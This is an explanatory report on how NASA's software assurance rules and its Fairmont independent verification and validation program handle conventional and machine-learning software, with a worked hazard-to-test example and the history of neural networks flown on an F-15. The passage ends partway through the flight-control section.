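# How NASA Software Assurance and Independent Verification Have Adapted to Machine Learning

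## What NASA requires of ordinary software

Software assurance is the work of establishing justified confidence that a program does what its makers intend and nothing else. NASA has rules for every kind of software it uses, from the flight computers of crewed spacecraft to the payroll system. The rules are based on a process in which engineers write down what the software must do, programmers write code to match, and a reviewer can trace each written requirement through the design and the code to a test. Nearly every step of this process is harder to apply to machine learning, in which a program learns its behavior from example data.

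### The two governing documents

NASA's software engineering rules are in NASA Procedural Requirements (NPR) 7150.2D, *NASA Software Engineering Requirements*, an internal directive that took effect on March 8, 2022, and expires on March 8, 2027 (NASA, 2022). Most of its rules apply to project managers. Each requirement contains the word "shall" and has a number with the prefix SWE, for software engineering. The directive does not prescribe a development method, so a team may work in short agile cycles or in one long sequence. It applies to contractors and the Jet Propulsion Laboratory only to the extent that their contracts incorporate it, and it does not apply retroactively to existing systems such as the Hubble telescope's software.

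NASA's *Software Assurance and Software Safety Standard* (NASA-STD-8739.8B, 2022) governs the people who check the engineers' work. Its central table lists each engineering requirement with the tasks that assurance staff must perform on it. Until 2020, NASA had separate standards for software assurance and software safety. Revision A merged them, and Revision B, approved on September 8, 2022, aligned the text with 7150.2D. NASA also maintains a wiki-based handbook, NASA-HDBK-2203, with practical guidance on meeting both 7150.2D and the assurance standard.

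Both documents appear to be current. At the start of December 2026, NASA's software assurance page still directed visitors to Revision B, and no successor to 7150.2D had come out, three months before its expiration date. *Treating Data and Software as Strategic Assets and Accelerating AI* (Cowing, 2026) is a note in which NASA's deputy administrator, Matt Anderson, announced a new directive on data, software and AI. The directive makes the Chief Data and AI Officer the agency's authority on data and AI governance and sets up a board, chaired by Anderson, for agency-level decisions. Anderson mentioned neither of the older documents, and the changes he described concern data sharing and governance, not how engineers verify flight software.

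### Software classes

A project manager must assign one of six classes to every system and subsystem that contains software. The class depends on how NASA uses the software, how much people rely on it, how critical the system is to major programs, how complex it is and how much NASA has invested in it.

| Class | What it covers | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| A | Human-rated space software | Life support, launch abort selection, docking of crewed craft |
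| B | Robotic space systems and large-scale aircraft | Guidance and fault protection on a probe, primary instruments |
| C | Mission support, smaller aircraft, major research facilities | CubeSat missions, wind tunnel controls |
| D | Basic science, engineering design and research tools | Computer-aided design, secondary data analysis |
| E | Design concepts and exploratory research | Early prototypes, file format converters |
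| F | Business and general-purpose computing | Payroll, the NASA web portal |

If software seems to fit two classes, the higher one applies. The class determines how many of the directive's requirements the project must meet. Class A software must come from an organization rated at least Level 3 under the Capability Maturity Model Integration, an industry scheme for grading development practices. Class B normally needs Level 2, and the lower classes need no rating. A prototype may be Class E, with few requirements, while its developers explore an idea. Once a program agrees to fly it, NASA expects the developers to upgrade it to the class that fits its operational use. The same would apply to a neural network that starts as a laboratory experiment.

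### Safety-critical software

The class does not settle whether software is dangerous. For that, NASA gives five criteria, and software that meets any one of them is safety-critical:

- it causes or contributes to a hazardous condition or event;
- it controls or mitigates such a condition or event;
- it controls safety-critical functions;
- it limits the damage once a hazardous event has occurred;
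- it detects and reports a potentially hazardous state and takes corrective action.

A finding that software is safety-critical must rest on a hazard analysis, a study of the conditions that could cause harm and what would prevent them. Four of the five criteria can apply to software that only protects against harm. For example, a program that only detects overheating and shuts off a heater is safety-critical because people will rely on it.

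Under 7150.2D, safety-critical software must start in a known safe state, reject out-of-sequence commands that could cause a hazard, and require at least two independent operator actions for an override. No single software event may trigger an identified hazard. The directive also limits cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through code, to 15 for each safety-critical component, because code with many branches is hard to test. Class E software may not be safety-critical, so a prototype that meets one of the safety-critical criteria moves to Class D or higher.

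### Tailoring, and who may approve an exception

Hardly any project needs every rule, and NASA has a formal procedure for adjusting them, called tailoring. Each project keeps a Requirements Mapping Matrix, a table that lists the directive's requirements and records which ones the project will meet. An X marks a requirement as binding for a given class. To get relief from a binding requirement, a project must explain why, evaluate the risk and cite supporting material.

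The decision then belongs to a technical authority, an official whom NASA designates to rule on requirements in a field such as engineering or safety. The project's own manager has to accept the resulting risk formally but generally cannot grant the relief. (The complexity cap is an odd exception, since 7150.2D lets the project manager waive it with a written rationale.) Some requests need particular people:

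- The Chief of Safety and Mission Assurance at headquarters makes the final decision on any change to the requirement for independent verification.
- The agency's senior information security officer, or a delegate, must co-approve relief from cybersecurity rules.
- Where tailoring puts human safety at risk, the people who would bear the risk, or their official spokesperson, must formally agree to it, together with their supervisors.

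Disputes over a software class end with the NASA Chief Engineer.

Tailoring of the assurance standard follows the same decisions. The software class sets the first level of tailoring, and the project's matrix sets the second. At the third level, the assurance authority adjusts the checking tasks for the engineering requirements that remain. An outsider therefore does not learn much from a statement that a project complies with 7150.2D, and learns more from the signed matrix, which shows which rules the project kept, which it dropped and who agreed.

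### Engineers, assurance staff and independent verifiers

Verification checks that a product meets its written requirements, and validation checks that it serves its intended use. In the engineers' shorthand that both documents use, verification checks whether "you built it right" and validation checks whether "you built the right thing".

Engineers do most of the verification themselves. They write the requirements, design and code the software, review one another's work and run the tests, while the project manager is responsible for the result. Assurance staff check that this work was done and was adequate. NASA keeps the roles apart by defining "assure" as making certain that others have done a task and "ensure" as doing the task oneself. When the directive requires a manager to define acceptance criteria, for example, assurance staff confirm that the criteria exist and judge them against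 the handbook. They also audit the development process at least once every two years and keep a list of their findings, which the manager must track until they are closed.

Software assurance staff must also keep evidence of their own work. In the handbook, NASA's *SWE-022* describes objective evidence as an unbiased, documented fact showing that someone performed or confirmed an activity. Examples include a signature on a witnessed test, meeting minutes with an attendance list, and a dated note recording the percentage of hazards linked to requirements. Some of these records show only that a check took place, not how thorough it was. On small projects, one person may fill several roles as long as the required independence is maintained. The handbook also allows an assurance reviewer from the same organization as the developers, as a less desirable option that is still better than having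 no reviewer.

Independent verification and validation, or IV&V, adds reviewers who must be technically, managerially and financially independent of the developer. NASA's IV&V program is based in Fairmont, West Virginia. The directive requires IV&V for Category 1 projects, for Category 2 projects whose payloads fall in the top two risk classes, and for any other project that the head of a mission directorate selects. Managers of these projects must give the reviewers source code, data and development records, and respond to any issues they raise.

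### One requirement from hazard to acceptance

The appendix to the assurance standard gives an example about unfolding a spacecraft's solar arrays. The software should power off the deployment mechanism whenever it starts up. It should also wait for an "arm" command followed by a "fire" command within four processor cycles before it removes an inhibit, a design feature that blocks a function. Suppose a project writes the second part as requirement SR-14: "The software shall remove the deployment inhibit only after it receives an arm command followed by a fire command within four processor cycles." The project and requirement number are hypothetical, but the steps that follow come from NASA.

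The chain begins in the first phase of hazard analysis, when analysts list the functions that must work and those that must not. Solar array deployment belongs on both lists. The array must open in orbit, or the spacecraft loses power, but it must stay shut inside the rocket's nose cone, because unfolding there could wreck the vehicle. The analysts record early deployment as a hazard, and since software can cause it, the deployment software is safety-critical. They choose SR-14 as the control, and the project links the hazard to the requirement in its records so that anyone can trace from either one to the other.

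Reviewers next check that the requirement itself is clear, consistent with the others and verifiable on its own. "The software shall deploy the array safely" would fail because no test could show whether the software met it. SR-14 passes because it specifies two commands, their order and a time limit. The handbook estimates that a problem found only in testing costs about 14 times as much to fix as one found in the requirements.

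Designers then turn SR-14 into a small component with three states: safe, armed and fired. An arm command starts a counter, and if four cycles pass without a fire command, the component returns to safe. Before the second safety review, analysts check the design against the hazard. They also check the system around the component, because it can cause a sound design to fail. For instance, if two supposedly separate command paths both run through one electronic part, that part's failure defeats the redundancy.

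The code implements SR-14 as a single decision to remove the inhibit if the component is armed, a fire command has arrived, and the counter is at four or less. A reviewer can point to that line and name the requirement it serves. If a reviewer traces a line of code back and finds no requirement, either someone forgot to write one down or the software can do something that nobody asked for. The assurance standard gives this as a reason for the independent verifiers to compare code with requirements, since doing so guards against one source of unexpected behavior.

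Testers first try the normal case, sending arm and then fire two cycles later, and the inhibit should come off. Then they try to break the rule by sending fire alone, sending fire before arm, sending fire on the fifth cycle, and restarting the computer between the two commands. The array must stay shut each time. Every test has a written procedure, an expected result and a link to SR-14. NASA also requires tests that exercise each condition in the decision separately. If the project has IV&V, the independent verifiers must also confirm SR-14 with their own tests, because it traces to a hazard.

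The spacecraft could pass all those tests and still fail. If operators send the two commands separately by radio and the second always arrives on the sixth cycle, the array never opens. The code meets SR-14 exactly, but the requirement itself is wrong. Validation is meant to catch such errors, so NASA requires a trial of the whole system on the target hardware or on a high-fidelity simulation, which typically reproduces the exact processor and its timing.

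At the third safety review, analysts decide whether the test results allow them to close the hazard. Before delivery, the project must show that it has met or formally dealt with every requirement and fixed every defect it marked for repair. The customer receives the software with its as-built records. Years later, an engineer who wants to change the four-cycle limit can find the hazard it guards against and the tests to rerun.

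| Step | What the project records for SR-14 |
|---|---|
| Hazard analysis | Early deployment as a hazard, with software as a possible cause |
| Requirement | The text of SR-14 and its link to the hazard |
| Design | The three-state component and its counter |
| Code | The decision that removes the inhibit |
| Test | Procedures, results and any defects, each with a link to SR-14 |
| Acceptance | Closure of the hazard, as-built records |

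The directive requires the whole chain for Classes A, B and C. For Classes D and F, it drops the links through design and code but keeps those from requirements to tests and defects. The full chain covers only hazards that somebody thought of. To help analysts, the assurance standard lists well over 200 possible software causes of hazards, including stale data, wrong units, bit flips and confusing displays, but none concerns training data or a learned model.

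### How a neural network comes by its behavior

Suppose the same spacecraft carries a camera, and engineers want software to judge from a picture whether the array has opened fully. Rules for this are difficult to write because glare, shadow and viewing angle change the value of every pixel, and nobody can list all the patterns that mean "open". Engineers could use a neural network instead.

A neural network is a mathematical function made of many simple units, usually arranged in layers. Each unit multiplies its inputs by numbers called weights, adds the products, applies a simple fixed function to the sum, and passes the result to the next layer. The network takes in pixel values and outputs a score for "open". The weights determine which pictures get a high score. A small network may have a few hundred weights, and the largest language models have hundreds of billions or more.

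A training program, rather than a person, sets the weights. It usually starts with random values and a large set of pictures that people have labeled "open" or "not open". The program runs a picture through the network, measures how far the score is from the label, and calculates whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the error. It then adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error and repeats the process, often millions of times.

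One weight is enough to show the arithmetic. Let the network multiply its input *x* by a weight *w*, and let the error be the square of the difference between the output and the target *t*:

error = (*wx* − *t*)²

With *w* = 0.5, *x* = 2 and *t* = 3, the output is 1 and the error is 4. The slope of the error with respect to the weight is 2(*wx* − *t*)*x*, or −8, so raising *w* lowers the error. If the training program subtracts 0.05 times the slope from the weight, *w* becomes 0.9, the output rises to 1.8 and the error falls to 1.44. Training a real network repeats this step, adjusting all of its weights at once.

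The finished product consists of ordinary code and a file of weights. The code does little except multiply and add, and no line of it corresponds to SR-14's decision. A reviewer could read the code in an afternoon and learn almost nothing about which pictures the network will get wrong. That depends on the weights, and a single weight seldom has a meaning that anyone could tie to a requirement.

Developers therefore rely heavily on testing, and they hold back some of the labeled pictures from training for this purpose. A network with enough weights can overfit, which means that it fits its training pictures almost perfectly by picking up their accidental details and then does badly on new ones. Pictures not used in training give a fairer estimate of its performance. If it gets 20 out of 1,000 wrong, its error rate on similar pictures is probably near 2 percent. The estimate becomes unreliable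 if developers keep adjusting the network until it does well on those same pictures, so they commonly use a third set for adjustments. Machine-learning engineers call this the validation set, which has little to do with validation in NASA's sense. The estimate also holds only for pictures like those in the test. If all the test pictures came from a laboratory on Earth, the results may reveal little about how the network will perform in the harsh sunlight of orbit. This difference between the inputs used in training and testing and those in actual use is called distribution shift.

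Most networks stop learning before delivery because their developers freeze the weights, so the deployed network always computes the same function. NASA's existing rules can partly accommodate frozen weights. Under 7150.2D, projects must put software under configuration management, meaning recorded control over versions and changes, before they test it. The controlled items can include data. The directive also requires acceptance tests for loaded or uplinked data that affects how software behaves, which seems to include weights.

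Other networks keep adjusting their weights in use, for example to compensate for a damaged part, so the version in operation is no longer the one that testers examined. For conventional software, NASA requires regression testing, which means rerunning tests after a change to show that it has introduced no new defects. If a network adjusts itself many times a second, there is no time to rerun the tests between changes.

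## The independent verification and validation program

The IV&V program in Fairmont conducts NASA's most demanding review of critical software. NASA created the program in 1993, seven years after the space shuttle *Challenger* broke apart during launch. Whitman and Starn's *Adaptive Independent Verification and Validation (IV&V) Reduces Risk of Software Impacting Safety* traces it to recommendations by the National Research Council and by the presidential commission that investigated the accident. The program is administratively part of Goddard Space Flight Center, but the safety office at NASA headquarters guides its work. Goddard also manages spacecraft projects, so the program may review missions run by its own parent center.

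After the first Artemis flight in 2022, about 100 people from the program worked on Artemis, NASA's effort to return astronauts to the Moon. They covered the Orion capsule, its rocket, the launch site, mission control, a planned lunar station and the landers.

NASA's *Independent Verification and Validation Technical Framework* (2023), the program's main working procedure, has analysts ask whether a system's software will (1) do what it is supposed to do, (2) avoid doing what it is not supposed to do, and (3) respond as expected under adverse conditions. In the solar array tests described earlier, the normal case addresses the first question, the wrong command sequences address the second, and the restart between commands addresses the third. The second question is the hardest to answer for a neural network because nobody can list everything the network might do.

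### Three kinds of independence

Technical independence means the analysts take no part in developing the system and form their own understanding of the problem it solves. NASA expects this to reveal subtle errors that developers overlook. Managerial independence means the analysts work in a different organization from the developers and the program's managers. They choose which software to examine and how and when to examine it, and they report their findings without asking the developers for approval. Financial independence means a group outside the development organization controls the analysts' budget. The analysts need not control it themselves, but they must have enough money to finish their work.

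NASA's handbook topic *IV&V Surveillance* explains why a developer cannot get the same result by hiring more testers. Internal testers belong to the team and regard the product as partly theirs, which makes it hard for them to look for the team's mistakes.

The analysts still work closely with the project. They negotiate their plan with it, and the safety technical authority must agree to the final plan. Project staff may monitor the analysts' work, review their source data and audit their methods. NASA accepts this contact because findings are most useful while the developers can still act on them cheaply.

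Some contracts let a company choose and hire its own independent verifier. NASA can then set up a surveillance team, which attends meetings, reads the verifier's plan and asks for its results. The team normally does no technical analysis, so most of the problems it reports concern management or process. If the team sees a systemic weakness in the verifier's work, it may examine the software directly after negotiating access with the company. Although NASA forbids even a perceived conflict of interest between developer and verifier, a verifier that depends on the developer for its contract is in a weaker position than one with its own federal budget.

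### Which projects must use it

The rule that decides which projects need IV&V is SWE-141, which first appeared in Revision B of NASA's software engineering directive. NASA's *Software Independent Verification and Validation*, the handbook page on this rule, explains the two project categories that it names:

- Category 1 includes human spaceflight, projects that cost more than $1 billion over their lifetime, and projects with significant radioactive content.
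- Category 2 includes projects that cost between $250 million and $1 billion, and cheaper ones with high priority because of their importance, unproven technology or international partners. The payload classes that bring these projects under the rule are A and B.

Until the current revision, NASA's safety chief selected any additional projects for review. The heads of mission directorates, the NASA divisions that run missions, now make that choice, and they are also responsible for the missions' costs and schedules. The safety chief still rules on requests to drop a required review.

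IV&V should begin by Key Decision Point A, when NASA assesses a project's feasibility and decides whether to keep funding it. The Fairmont program does the work unless NASA approves another provider. If a project qualifies but NASA has no money for IV&V, the project must pay for it or obtain a waiver.

None of these criteria depends on machine learning. A neural network that helps land a crew would come under review because people are on board, but the same network on a low-cost, low-priority satellite would come under review only if a mission directorate requested it. The handbook mentions experimental designs and new software architectures as possible reasons for such a request.

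### How risk decides what analysts examine

Development teams are larger than their independent verifiers by orders of magnitude, so the verifiers cannot examine everything. NASA's principle is "appropriate assurance", which means balancing risk against the money and people available. Whitman and Starn describe a scoring method that rates each capability of a spacecraft, such as docking or temperature control, on three scales:

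- Consequence is the worst outcome if the capability fails.
- Software obligation is how much the capability depends on software to work, to monitor itself or to recover.
- Likelihood is how reasonable it is to suspect defects, given the complexity of the software and the developer's practices.

A software tool called A-SCAN turns these scores into a measure of how much checking each capability needs. Consequence and obligation set the target confidence. Likelihood sets the inherent confidence, which is the trust that the developer's own work deserves before any independent review. The difference is the work left for the analysts:

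required confidence = target confidence − inherent confidence

Suppose analysts set a target of 0.90 for the solar array software because an early deployment could destroy the rocket, and they judge its inherent confidence to be 0.65. The gap is 0.25, and they plan enough analysis to close it. If another function has a target of 0.60 and an inherent confidence of 0.70, it needs no independent analysis. (The numbers are invented.)

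Each objective in the program's technical framework, such as confirming that the code matches the design, has a weight in the tool. Meeting more objectives, using a more rigorous method, or having better evidence increases confidence, while defects reduce it according to their number and severity. The calculation draws on Dempster-Shafer theory, which separates evidence for a claim, evidence against it, and ignorance. An analyst might assign 0.6 to belief that a function works and 0.1 to disbelief, leaving 0.3 as uncertainty that ordinary probability would require assigning to belief or disbelief.

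The confidence score reflects how far the analysts have explored the possible threats to the software, and it depends on weights and starting values that people chose. Whitman and Starn warn that it does not measure reliability, so a score of 0.9 does not mean that the software will work nine times out of ten. Its main use is to compare areas on a common scale. Before the teams adopted it, "high risk" could mean one thing to the Orion analysts and another to those working on the rocket, which made it hard to give a consistent account of risk for the first Artemis flight.

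The IV&V Project Execution Plan records which products the analysts will examine, how rigorously they will examine them, and which of the standard's tasks they will do only in part or leave out.

### What analysts receive and what happens to a defect

Besides the material that project managers must hand over, the analysts seek access to the systems where a project stores its documents and tracks its problems. The plan sets out their rights to proprietary and classified information. They attend technical meetings, inspections and milestone reviews, and they search their own records of earlier missions for work they can reuse.

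The technical framework defines software to include any data that a program uses directly and that affects its behavior. A neural network's weights fit this definition. Analysts must also verify the acceptance tests that projects run on loaded or uplinked data.

Some of the framework's other objectives are harder to apply to a network. Under the framework, analysts should check whether the test inputs are a fair sample of all possible inputs, including rare and invalid ones. For a network that reads camera images, the answer depends on which images the developers collected. Engineers should also know how a complex algorithm was derived, so that others can maintain it later. For a network, the nearest equivalent is a record of its training.

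When an analyst finds a defect, the program records it in a Technical Issue Memorandum. Suppose the counter in the solar array software starts one cycle late, so that a "fire" command in the fifth cycle still works. The analyst would describe the fault and rate its severity. Issues at severity 1 or 2 go through an extra internal peer review before the project receives them. The project's managers, engineers and assurance staff receive the memorandum, and the program tracks it until it is closed. If analysts suspect a problem but have not confirmed a defect, they report a risk and recommend ways to reduce it.

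NASA requires the analysts to ensure that the project addresses every defect they identify, though addressing a defect does not necessarily mean repairing it. At milestone reviews, the analysts report any severe issues and recommend what the project should do next. Managers decide whether the mission proceeds, so the program's influence depends on evidence and on access to people who can act on it.

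### Following the risk on Orion

The program changed its planning methods before machine learning became a common concern. *Agile approach to assuring the safety-critical embedded software for NASA's Orion spacecraft* (Smith, Bradbury and colleagues, 2019) describes a team of 22 analysts with more than 800,000 lines of flight code to check. Lockheed Martin, the developer, released a new version every three months. The analysts often reported a fault months late, after the developer had fixed it or moved on to other work. They treated each large area of software as wholly in or out of scope and usually reassessed risk only a couple of times a year.

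In August 2016, four analysts began to test another approach, which the team called "follow the risk". They started with something the spacecraft had to do, asked what could go wrong with it, and then gathered evidence from the relevant documents, code and tests. As a trial, they returned to documents they had already reviewed and found several very serious issues they had missed the first time. A second reading of any document may reveal new faults, so the trial does not show how much the method itself helped.

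The rest of the team spent about ten weeks studying its areas of the software and wrote nearly 300 assurance objectives, each stating a conclusion the analysts hoped to reach before launch. Whitman and Starn give a simple example from another context, in which the thermal control system must prevent a runaway heater from damaging sensitive instruments. Analysts split this into two smaller objectives. The design must include either a thermostat or a heater too weak to exceed the safe temperature, and the tests must show that the system detects a runaway heater, isolates it and recovers.

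The whole team switched to the new approach in February 2017 and began making a new plan every 12 weeks. It first divided each 12-week period into three-week blocks, as many software developers do, but dropped the blocks when the analysis proved hard to split into pieces that small. Some experienced analysts struggled with the change, and some people disliked having to choose their own analyses.

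Within a year, the team was finding issues of the highest severity at twice the previous rate, although its overall rate of discovery had fallen. The team also cut its reporting delay from months to weeks. Smith and colleagues, three of whom worked on or ran the reviews, attribute the improvement to the new planning approach. They do not say how many high-severity issues the team found, and the software was changing over the same period. The shorter delay is easier to credit to the new approach, because it follows directly from working in smaller steps.

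The Artemis teams later adopted the method and linked their objectives in an assurance case, a structured argument that connects each claim about a system to the evidence for it. Once the remaining risk in one area is acceptable, the analysts move to another. They can return if new information makes the earlier area look riskier.

### Software whose behavior is in data

Conventional software can also have behavior that reviewers will not find in its code. In the presentation *Adaptive IV&V for Increasingly Complex Software Systems*, Deadrick, the program's director, reports that spacecraft developers increasingly express complex behavior through data.

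A hypothetical table of responses to faults might include a row that switches the spacecraft to a backup heater if a battery stays below 5 degrees for three readings. The code reads each row and carries out the instruction, so it may stay the same for years while engineers add rows or change the limits. A reviewer could approve the code and still miss a row that switches off the wrong heater.

Deadrick lists several difficulties. Data changes often and is less readable than code. Projects may put less emphasis on testing the complete system as it will fly. Systems engineers can also be in charge of the data while software engineers are in charge of the code, so both groups may miss a fault in how the data and code work together.

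The program responded with Python modules that include parsers, which read and process the data, and constraint checks, which enforce rules on it. For the table above, a constraint might require every temperature limit to be within the sensor's range and every response to refer to an existing device. Such checks can run again whenever the table changes.

A file of neural network weights is also data that controls behavior, and a parser can confirm that the file is complete and has the right format. Its contents are harder to check, because an engineer can explain why a limit of 5 degrees should not be 50 but seldom has such a rule for a single weight. The tools and the broad definition of software therefore help with part of the problem, but an analyst cannot use either to determine what a network has learned.

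### Simulation and AI tools

Artemis analysts can run their own tests in ARRISTOTLE, a software simulation of the rocket, the Orion capsule and the launch site that runs the actual flight and ground software. They can introduce a fault, pause the simulation to inspect the system, and study detailed logs afterwards. Whitman and Starn see the most value in testing failures that involve several systems, because a project's own tests include only a limited set of abnormal conditions and other test facilities may be unable to run the combined scenario.

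The program has also applied AI to its own work. Deadrick describes a project to add AI to a requirements analysis tool, including machine learning to help prioritize analyses. Staff at JSTAR, the program's test laboratory, applied machine learning to test coverage. The presentation gives no accuracy figures for either effort, so it doesn't show how well the tools perform. Ranking mistakes do relatively little harm if analysts still examine the lower-ranked items, but the risk grows when analysts don't have time to reach them.

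NASA (2026) profiled Fletcher Newell, an engineer in Fairmont who began there as a high school intern. As a student, he researched AI safety for spacecraft that learn on their own and joined a team assessing the safety of vision-based navigation for planetary landings. During his last internship, he worked with teams exploring how to use generative AI responsibly in mission assurance.

Using AI as a tool is different from verifying it as a product. The program had studied neural networks for flight control years earlier, but Deadrick still described methods for verifying autonomy and machine learning as an evolving area of research in which accepted practice was "still unclear". His unanswered questions included how analysts should identify the risks.

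### Evidence of its value

Much of the published evidence of the program's benefits comes from NASA and from people who worked on the reviews. In a lesson NASA recorded, four spaceflight projects at the Jet Propulsion Laboratory reported clear benefits beyond those of their own checks. Newell identified more than 70 issues with clear mission impact in the planned lunar station and a later spacecraft, SR-1 Freedom, and the program named him its engineer of the year for 2025. These reports show that the analysts find problems that projects consider important, but not how many of those problems the projects would have found anyway.

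The handbook suggests a measure that comes closer:

defect detection effectiveness = defects found by IV&V ÷ all defects found × 100

If the analysts find 30 of a project's 200 known defects, the result is 15 percent. The formula counts trivial and fatal faults equally, so Orion's percentage could have fallen even as the analysts found more serious issues. It also leaves out defects that nobody found. A stronger study would compare missions with and without independent review, but NASA reserves that review mainly for its largest and riskiest projects, so a fair comparison is difficult.

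The program's own records show that it has missed some things. Analysts found serious issues in the space shuttle and International Space Station software well after operations began. In April 2021, the program revised its technical framework because analysts had concentrated on tests and overlooked requirements that projects verify in other ways, such as by inspection.

NASA's usual example of what can happen without thorough independent review is the loss of the Mars Climate Orbiter in 1999. The cause was a unit conversion error that nobody caught during design, development or testing. The handbook attributes the loss partly to a lack of comprehensive independent validation and suggests that a rigorous IV&V effort could have found the error early. The IV&V program had existed for six years when the orbiter was lost, but SWE-141 came later.

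The handbook's judgment is plausible, since NASA now requires analysts to check the interfaces between software components, where mismatched units often appear. But it was made with hindsight. Analysts would have had to include the relevant interface in their plan, and a risk-based plan always excludes some checks.

### Funding and staff

The program's financial independence protects it from developers but not from cuts to NASA's budget. For fiscal 2026, the Trump administration proposed reducing the program's funding to $13.8 million from $43.3 million in fiscal 2024, a cut of 68 percent. The Dominion Post's *NASA responds to questions about budget cut for Fairmont IV&V facility* gives the breakdown:

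| NASA account | Fiscal 2024 | Proposed for fiscal 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safety, Security and Mission Services | $39.2 million | $9.9 million |
| Exploration | $3.3 million | $2.0 million |
| Space Operations | $0.8 million | $0.7 million |
| Science | $0 | $1.2 million |
| Total | $43.3 million | $13.8 million |

NASA said it wanted to restructure the program as part of a wider consolidation and that the $9.9 million would support software assurance for future Moon and Mars missions. It did not tell the newspaper how many jobs or services it would cut. Senator Shelley Moore Capito and Representative Riley Moore, both of West Virginia, worked to preserve the funding. A cut of that size would have left much more software out of the analysts' plans, or pushed more projects to pay for reviews themselves or ask for waivers.

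In 2026, NASA began to bring the program's work in-house. Until then, the program had relied heavily on contractors, including Whitman and Starn, who worked for SAIC. NASA Watch's *NASA Wallops/ NASA IV&V* (2026) reproduces a May 5 message in which Goddard's acting director announced that the center would move mission-critical positions into the civil service, starting in Fairmont. She said the change, made under a directive from NASA administrator Jared Isaacman, would strengthen NASA's technical authority and keep expertise inside the agency.

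NASA reported 51 hires at the facility, and Newell and 48 colleagues took the oath on August 10, 2026. Newell, for example, had worked there as a contractor since early 2025, so the 51 hires were not necessarily all additional analysts.

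## Early neural networks in NASA flight control

NASA flew neural networks on a crewed aircraft before it had a settled way to verify them. Starting in 1999, engineers at Dryden Flight Research Center tested several networks on a modified F-15 fighter for the Intelligent Flight Control System project. They wanted pilots to be able to keep control of an aircraft after damage or a jammed control surface. *Verification & Validation Of Neural Networks For Aerospace Systems* (Mackall, Nelson and Schumman, 2002) reports that at least ten aircraft had suffered major flight control failures over the previous 30 years, with more than 1,100 deaths.

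A conventional flight control program contains a fixed model of how the aircraft responds to its control surfaces. If a surface jams, the model becomes inaccurate. A neural network that keeps learning could correct for this even if nobody had foreseen the failure, but engineers could not retest the network each time it changed.

The test aircraft had no mechanical linkages between the pilot's controls and the moving surfaces, so every command went through a computer. Engineers could therefore simulate a failure by having the software freeze a surface or move it wrongly.

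### A network trained before flight

The first network did the work of a lookup table. It took in the aircraft's speed, altitude, angle of attack (the angle between the wing and the oncoming air), sideslip and control surface positions, and calculated numbers called stability and control derivatives. These express how strongly the aircraft reacts to a change, such as the turning force on the nose when the angle of attack increases. A separate controller used the derivatives to fly the aircraft. Engineers froze the network's weights before takeoff.

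The network flew in 1999, and the aircraft handled worse in pitch than it should have. Williams-Hayes (2004), in *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System*, explains that engineers had trained the network on data for the aircraft with square engine nozzles, although the aircraft now had round ones. The engineers realized this only after the flights. Test data from the same source would have contained the same error, so the network could have passed its accuracy test (verification, in NASA's terms) and still been wrong about the aircraft (a failure of validation).

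When the project resumed in 2001, the team decided not to retrain the network. They flew it again in 2002 and deliberately left its known error in place to test whether a second network could detect the error in flight.

### The 2002 report on verification

Mackall and his co-authors worked with groups at Dryden and at NASA's Ames Research Center. They kept the steps of an industry standard for ordinary software and added checks for neural networks where necessary.

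| Step | What changed for a neural network |
|---|---|
| Contract and planning | Little, except that the team needs neural network experts |
| Requirements | They must cover the learning algorithm, training data, acceptable errors and when to stop training |
| Design | Engineers train and test repeatedly, and analyze the network mathematically |
| Code | Ordinary tests apply to the code, but not to the training |
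| Integration | Ordinary interface checks, with attention to the form and scale of the data |
| Documentation | Little |
| Validation | Simulators and flight tests as before, plus checks for gaps in the data and for failed inputs |

The biggest additions were in requirements and design. Mackall and colleagues give a rule of thumb for the number of training examples, *N*, where *W* is the number of weights and *e* is the allowed error:

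*N* ≈ *W* / *e*

A network with 200 weights and an allowed error of 1 percent would need about 20,000 examples. The examples must also cover the whole range of flight conditions, because a network can have a low average error and still fit one part of that range badly.

Engineers tested the network at points between those in the training data. The training data included sideslip angles of 2, 5 and 7.5 degrees, for example, and the test used 3.5 and 6.25. They also looked for sudden jumps in the output by dividing the change in output by a small change in input. If an output still went outside its permitted range, the software could clip it to the nearest permitted value. Clipping can be dangerous if the range is wrong, as a lower altitude limit of zero would be over Death Valley, which lies below sea level.

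The report proposes five measures for evaluating networks: learning time, response time, accuracy, repeatability and robustness when something fails. It sets no general pass marks, but a sample specification limits the error in any derivative to 15 percent and the average error to less than 5 percent.

Its section on IV&V contains nothing specific to neural networks. A draft NASA policy at the time required independent review for crewed missions and for programs costing more than $100 million. Reviewers would repeat the developers' checks at each step, except for informal testing, and could run the official acceptance test. But to find the nozzle error, a reviewer would have had to ask which aircraft the data described, because repeating a test on the same data would not have exposed it.

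The report deals mainly with networks whose weights are frozen. It leaves a full treatment of networks that learn in flight to later research.

### The guidance that followed

Taylor, Darrah and Moats (2003) surveyed that research in *Verification and validation of neural networks*. They accepted that testing a network on data similar to its training data was adequate in most cases, but not for complex safety-critical or mission-critical systems. Networks that learned during operation made verification and validation harder. Several experimental methods existed, but none had become dominant.

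The IV&V program in Fairmont then contracted the Institute for Scientific Research, whose staff also helped build the F-15 system, to write a guide to verifying adaptive systems. *Methods and Procedures for the Verification and Validation of Artificial Neural Networks* (Taylor, 2005) collected promising techniques as a first step, when no standard existed.

The guide, *Guidance for the Verification and Validation of Neural Networks* (Pullum, Taylor and Darrah, 2007), came out two years later and supplements the 1998 edition of the IEEE standard for software verification. It follows the standard's processes from acquisition to maintenance and adds topics such as hazard analysis, training data, stability and monitors that run during operation. It also covers configuration management of a network's training and design, which gives a project a record of how it arrived at a particular set of weights.

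### Networks that learned in flight

In the summer of 2003, the F-15 team flew a network that learned in flight but had no control over the aircraft. A separate program estimated the derivatives from sensor readings and compared them with those from the pre-trained network. The learning network stored the differences so it could retrieve them when the aircraft returned to similar flight conditions. It used only estimates that passed a set of confidence tests, and its results went only to a recorder and the control room.

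The system found an error in the old network. In two automated maneuvers, it changed the derivative that links pitching force to angle of attack by nearly the same amount, more than 50 percent. Some other corrections were less consistent. When Williams-Hayes put the corrections into a simulator, the predicted handling improved from the second-best standard level to the best. The flights therefore gave good evidence that the system could detect an error, but the evidence that it would help a pilot came only from simulation.

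The second design, which flew in 2006, did change the controls, to reduce the difference between the aircraft's response and that of an ideal model. A conventional controller made the main corrections, and three small networks added their own to the pitch, roll and yaw commands. They received the pilot's commands, sensor readings and the remaining errors, but no information about what had failed.

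The networks adjusted each weight by a rule that also appears, in slightly different notation, in the flight reports:

change in *w* = −*G*(*ub* + *L*|*u*|*w*) × *dt*

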